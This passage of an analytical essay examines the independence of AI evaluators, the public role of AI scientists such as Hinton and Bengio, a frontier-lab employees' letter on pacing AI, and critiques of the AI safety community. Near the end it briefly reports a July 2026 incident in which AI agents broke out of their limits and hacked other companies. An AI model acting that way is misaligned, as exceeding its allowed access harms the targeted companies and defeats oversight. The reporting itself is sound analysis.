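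Kalkar and colleagues warn that if this becomes the normal form of independent evaluation, the developer's interests will shape the questions. They also cite work by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy organization, on the "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and lab staff, who often know one another and think alike about AI risk. Evaluators who share the staff's assumptions will miss the same things. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point, since an evaluator with access to a lab may still use poor methods.

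*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for a different tie, to the effective altruism movement. Financial dependence on a lab should make an evaluator lenient, while a conviction that AI may destroy humanity should make it strict. An evaluator could have both biases, and they would not reliably cancel out, because leniency affects what it writes about a particular company while conviction affects which dangers it looks for.

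METR's record is the best available test of the charge of leniency. In May 2026 it published *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, based partly on confidential material. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research was very low. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic continued to give METR access and widened it five months later.

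In a personal comment in November, Ajeya Cotra went further than METR's report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. She said Anthropic seemed already to have crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In July, Anthropic had judged that Opus 5 fell short of that threshold. Cotra was reading a later and better-informed study, so both judgments may have been right at the time. Either way, METR's access had produced public grounds for doubting a lab's rating of itself.

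Redactions made the same study harder to check, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions. If the redacted details would have helped other developers, as Anthropic maintains, publishing them would have been reckless. Readers then have to rely on METR, which at least has less to gain than Anthropic from a reassuring answer.

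The evidence so far suggests that working inside a lab has given METR knowledge without making it compliant. That evidence is less informative about the others, since METR has an established reputation and accepts no fee from the labs. A new firm that needs its first contract renewed is in a weaker position, and new firms are the ones whose reports Anthropic reserves the right to approve.

Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would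 search their phones for messages to third parties. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees will tell evaluators less if they believe Balesni.

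## AI scientists as specific intellectuals

Some of the employees who inform evaluators inside AI labs also address the public. In 1976 Foucault listed computer experts among the specialists whose political role he expected to grow. Fifty years later, several of the best-known computer scientists warn that AI may escape human control or wipe out humanity. They speak about everyone's future, as a universal intellectual would, but people listen because of what they know about neural networks. Foucault saw the same combination in Oppenheimer. He tied an expert's position to class, conditions of work and the politics of truth. For AI scientists, these factors raise questions about money, access to the systems they warn about, and their place among the institutions that decide which claims count as true.

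### Geoffrey Hinton outside Google

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, spent decades developing neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models. Google bought his company in 2013 and employed him until May 2023, when he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. Later that month he signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, written by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. In September 2026 he briefed Congress.

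Leaving Google removed Hinton's most obvious conflict of interest, because he no longer depends on a lab for his income. But he now has no more right than any other outsider to see a lab's unreleased models. His advice may suffer for it, as Oppenheimer thought General Groves's advice did after Groves left government work.

How much Hinton's departure from Google matters depends on the claim he is making. One of his main arguments is that digital models may come to know far more than any human being because they can share knowledge faster. People pass on what they know slowly, by talking or demonstrating, while thousands of copies of one model can each learn from different data and then combine the changes to the numbers that store what they learned. Hinton can judge how networks learn as well outside Google as inside it. He is in a much worse position to judge whether a particular lab's monitors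 would catch a model that tried to evade them. His argument that such systems might take control relies partly on views about power and motives, on which he has no special training.

Hinton's standing comes largely from prizes. The Nobel committee gave him a share of the 2024 physics prize for his research on neural networks, but the title now also accompanies his opinions about extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* introduced a call to prohibit superintelligence by pointing out that its supporters included five Nobel laureates and "the two most cited scientists of all time". *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of academic papers on existential risk, observes that the support of acclaimed scientists gives such warnings legitimacy and media attention. But prizewinners disagree about the risk. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's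 highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks that fears of an AI takeover are misplaced.

Hinton is therefore closer to Bourdieu's Zola than to Foucault's specific intellectual. He earned his authority in one field and uses it on a question that extends well beyond that field. Foucault would have worried about this use of scientific authority, as he did about Zola's use of medical theories, though Hinton understands his own science far better than Zola understood medicine.

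### Yoshua Bengio in the chair

Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, began with the same kind of appeal. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* lists him with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among more than 1,100 people who signed the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which called on labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He then moved into official work, chairing the International AI Safety Report and, from October 2024, a European Commission working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

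No frontier lab pays Bengio, but he does have financial ties. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI, with money from donors who include the Future of Life Institute, the publisher of the pause letter. Like Hinton, he lacks an employee's view of the newest models. As chair of the report he can consult many experts, but he depends on what the labs choose to release.

Hinton can persuade a senator, but Bengio helps write the documents that officials cite and the rules that companies sign. Foucault told intellectuals to work on the institutions that produce truth, and no other well-known scientist who warns about AI has done so as directly. However, the court psychiatrists also worked for public authorities, and they answered the questions those authorities set. Bengio has a milder version of their problem. As chair of the International AI Safety Report, he must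 fairly describe a dispute in which he has publicly taken a side. The report sets out the range of expert opinion, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it.

Bareis and colleagues cite Bengio's appointment as a sign that the story of catastrophic AI is shaping policy, but this is weak evidence. The AI Act already obliged developers to deal with "systemic risks" from the most capable models, so the Commission needed someone who understood such models whether or not it feared extinction. The appointment does mean that one of the main people warning of catastrophe helped shape the rules.

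### Eleven hundred employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The list of signers that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 names, including 533 people at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. In the text reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers warn that AI which automates its own development could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They say that no company or country can accept the consequences of slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

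The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers and said they "don't want a pause" but want the option of one.

Money is the obvious reason for doubt. Two weeks earlier Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, had written that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees would soon be billionaires or worth tens of millions. Their wealth depends on the labs' growth, so a real slowdown could cost them a great deal. A warning against one's own financial interest deserves some weight, but the signers have given nothing up so far. A slowdown that bound every company might even protect the leading labs from newer rivals. One signer at OpenAI seems to have had this in mind when he called his endorsement conflicted and said he was "firmly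 opposed to regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control its regulator.

The employees' great advantage is access, and the best of the 70 public comments on the list use it. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of the work there every month, including designing and analysing experiments. His colleague Alex Cloud reported that he wrote his own code a year earlier and now writes none. Both men were describing their own jobs, so they didn't need a general theory of history. Foucault had this kind of speech in mind when he contrasted the expert in a laboratory with the writer who speaks for all.

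Much of the rest is more general. One comment is a reminder to think of everything people love, and another compares the proposal to seat belts. The signers also include a recruiter, a salesman and a content producer, who may have sensible opinions about AI but know no more about its dangers than an attentive reader. The number 1,134 therefore measures how widely the labs' staff share a worry, not how much inside evidence there is for it.

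The signers disagreed with one another as well. One Anthropic employee did not think the current pace was dangerous, while an OpenAI employee was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Another Anthropic employee wanted binding regulation immediately, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that any tools would not be "expansive or excessive". They could all sign because signing did not commit anyone to a view on when or whether to slow down. Nolan calls the text's language careful and slightly vague.

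SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that every signer worked at a company building frontier models. Their employment qualified them to sign, which helps explain how 267 people could sign anonymously and still count. A reader who sees "Anonymous, Google" cannot judge the person's expertise and has to rely on the company's name.

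### Oppenheimer's employer and theirs

The government that employed Oppenheimer took away his clearance after he opposed the hydrogen bomb. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, approved of the employees' letter. OpenAI said in a statement, reprinted by Mowshowitz, that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. Anthropic endorsed the letter after calling in June for a coordinated way to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it personally, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

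This makes a signature weaker evidence of what the signer believes. Oppenheimer's advice gave some reason to think him sincere, because he lost so much by giving it. An employee who signs a text that the company helped to write risks little, and outsiders cannot easily separate the employee's judgment from the company's position. Critics such as Kayser-Bril, who sees existential risk as the industry's most successful strategy, will see this as confirming their suspicion. But the employees may have convinced their employers, or both may have looked at the same evidence, and a belief is not doubtful just because one's boss shares it. Amodei and many of his staff had worried about these risks for years before the letter.

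A better test is a letter that conflicts with an employer's interests. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes one about military AI. Anthropic had rejected an arrangement with the Department of War, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept it. The signers accused officials of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". These employees opposed the state over the use of their own work while their companies stood to gain from agreeing. Oppenheimer's position in 1949 was closer to theirs than to that of the July signers.

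Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the July signers, compared an "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Another signer from OpenAI wrote that the Manhattan Project had thought it might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere and tested the bomb anyway. The physicists had worried about nitrogen, not oxygen, and before the test they calculated that it would not ignite. The mistake does not undermine his argument that fear of a rival makes governments reckless, but it shows that experts can make amateur mistakes outside their field.

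### One community or several?

Hinton, Bengio and the employees hold different posts, but a group of researchers then at Princeton suspected that such people are less separate than they look. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously) have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

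The researchers mapped where these ideas came from and then examined four sites where the community forms and sustains itself:

- web forums and career advice;
- AI forecasting;
- research on AI safety;
- prize competitions.

The sites reinforce one another. A student might read a forecast on a forum, take career advice that leads to a safety job at a lab, and post research on the same forum for the next student to read. In one actual case, Coefficient Giving supported forecasting research that then influenced its own grants.

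Ahmed has been more forthright about influence in interviews. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the team began work in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was putting money from his cryptocurrency business into the field. She said some computer science professors used his foundation's grants to take a term off teaching, without looking into the ideas behind the money. Asked whether the community habitually disclosed its funding, as critics demand of research paid for by tobacco companies, she said that forum users had instead advised one another not to mention the link to effective altruism. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she added that philanthropists pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on TIME magazine's recent lists of influential people in AI came from AI safety.

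The complaint about disclosure is the strongest of these, and the late disclosure of OpenAI's funding for FrontierMath shows that the problem isn't confined to charities. The one-fifth share of a magazine's list is harder to interpret, because everyone else holds the other four-fifths. The 2024 study, by its own account, does not examine other communities in depth, so it cannot show that AI safety is more closed than, say, cancer research, which has its own career paths, prizes and large donors.

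Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, cites the study but finds the community international, interdisciplinary and impossible to define precisely, and notes that its best-known demand, the 2023 moratorium, did nothing to slow the labs. Frazier had a journalism fellowship of the kind that Ahmed criticizes, a tie that is relevant but doesn't justify rejecting his argument. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, which is itself close to the field, supports Ahmed's picture. It argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems.

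The published research is varied. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 from the two main AI ethics conferences. Ethics researchers mostly studied injustice and harms that had already happened, and safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate dangers from new abilities, but both worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against assuming that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist. Their earlier study, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), found that peer-reviewed safety research covers many risks besides extinction. These surveys count papers, however, while Ahmed and colleagues were writing about money, careers and access to politicians, and one part of a varied field can still get most of the attention in Washington.

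### Eighty-one papers on existential risk

To examine the arguments themselves, Bareis and colleagues searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 for papers that linked AI with existential risk, catastrophe, extinction or loss of control. They found 233 entries, or 188 without duplicates. After reading the abstracts, they read 110 papers in full and kept the 81 that met their criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each of these, asking how it defined AI and risk, how it handled time and probability, and which social and economic conditions it took for granted.

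Bareis and colleagues found bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when a catastrophic tipping point would arrive. Many papers treated AI as a human rival, and some defined dangerous AI by its inner life. One predicted that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality, and another dated a new epoch from the moment when machines acquire self-consciousness. Few papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of the large technology companies. Bareis and colleagues conclude that people should worry less about the worst imaginable outcome and look more closely at how AI is built into society now, since any future AI will grow out of those arrangements.

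The criticism of the papers on machine consciousness is fair, because a system need not be conscious to do damage, but it applies more narrowly than the review's title suggests. Bareis and colleagues chose the two databases because they expected indexed journals to hold arguments to a high standard, but found many of the arguments poor. Their result counts against both the papers and the databases' reputation. They also acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Their search excluded system cards and most of the labs' technical reports, so the review offers little basis for judging the evidence that employees at Anthropic or OpenAI have in mind.

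The researchers sometimes describe the politics carelessly. For example, they list the investor Marc Andreessen among those who helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, although he has called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error".

The evidence has also changed since September 2024. Bareis and colleagues describe claims about uncontrollable AI as impossible to prove or disprove. That remains true of human extinction, but some of the steps towards loss of control can be tested. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, AI systems were observed breaking out of their limits in pursuit of a goal someone had given them. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Nothing in the incident required self-awareness or a wish to survive. It supports the worry about control and makes the papers about sentient machines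 seem irrelevant, but it does not show how likely a catastrophe is.

### A code for safety research

If safety research looks like the product of a closed circle, one answer is to make its claims easier for outsiders to check. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for this purpose. It starts from a difference in the burden of proof. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, for which one good result is enough, but safety researchers often have to show that a system will not do something, even when an adversary provokes it or it hides what it can do. A model that behaves well in 99.9% of tests may still be unacceptable, and the failures in the other 0.1% are more informative than the average.

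The code requires researchers to submit their claims to hostile tests and verification by independent teams, and to state what remains uncertain. A four-level scale governs disclosure when full publication would reveal dangerous information or trade secrets. Navaie wants to open the research record to inspection, so that a sceptic can contest a claim without first joining the community that produced it. He does not offer to certify any AI system as safe.

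Navaie scored ten alignment papers to see how far current practice falls short. None reported an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its central claim. Nine stated their limits or remaining risks, which counts against the idea that the whole field makes unsupported claims, though Navaie calls this a low bar. With only ten papers, the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28%. Navaie also wrote the code and did all the scoring himself. In a separate exercise on eight papers, the code's scoring guide gave consistent results, with an agreement of 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

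As Navaie discusses, a lab or research group that adopts the proposed strict rules alone will publish more slowly than its rivals, so funders, journals or regulators would have to require the rules of everyone. Verifiers might also come from the same few organizations as the researchers. Ahmed and colleagues' complaint would then still apply, because people who share assumptions can check one another's calculations without questioning what they chose to calculate.

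### People with knowledge and no standing

Navaie includes affected communities among those who should be able to contest a safety claim, but few such communities can do so now. In a lecture of January 1976, a few months before *Truth and Power*, Foucault used the term "subjugated knowledges" for knowledge that people such as psychiatric patients, nurses and delinquents have from their own situation and that experts rank too low to count.

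The workers who label training data are a clear case. In January 2023 TIME reported that employees of a contractor in Kenya had read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, to train a filter to recognize such text. They took home less than $2 an hour. Some said they had to label up to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, though the contractor gave a much lower figure. The pace of the work affects the quality of the labels, and so how far anyone should trust the filter. The labellers know that pace better than the engineers who received the data do. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research covers conversations with OpenAI employees, so a contractor's labeller in Nairobi would fall outside it. Several former workers took their complaints to Kenya's parliament instead.

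Researchers who study users face a related obstacle. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts on AI safety and ethics discussed why research with human subjects has such a small role in the field. One said that the field does not yet accept human studies "as a necessary component of evaluation", and another said that even at mixed conferences the safety groups have the money and the presence. The field accepts a model's answers to test questions as evidence almost automatically, but it usually treats an account of how the same model affected someone as an anecdote at first.

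In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches because facial recognition software had matched his driving licence photograph to a blurred security video. During questioning, he held the picture of the thief next to his own face to show they were different men. He was right, but he spent about 30 hours in custody. The police gave the software's match more weight than a comparison anyone in the room could make.

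Local knowledge has limits too. Williams knew he was not the thief, but it took laboratory studies to establish how often the software made such mistakes. A labeller cannot tell whether a new model would break out of its test environment. People with local knowledge need a way to put it on record, where others can check it. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue in which Ahmed's study appeared, pointed Hendrix to European data protection law, under which a person who objects to an automated decision can have a human review it. Williams had no such right and sued, with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union. In a 2024 settlement, the Detroit police agreed to stop arresting people based on a facial recognition match alone.
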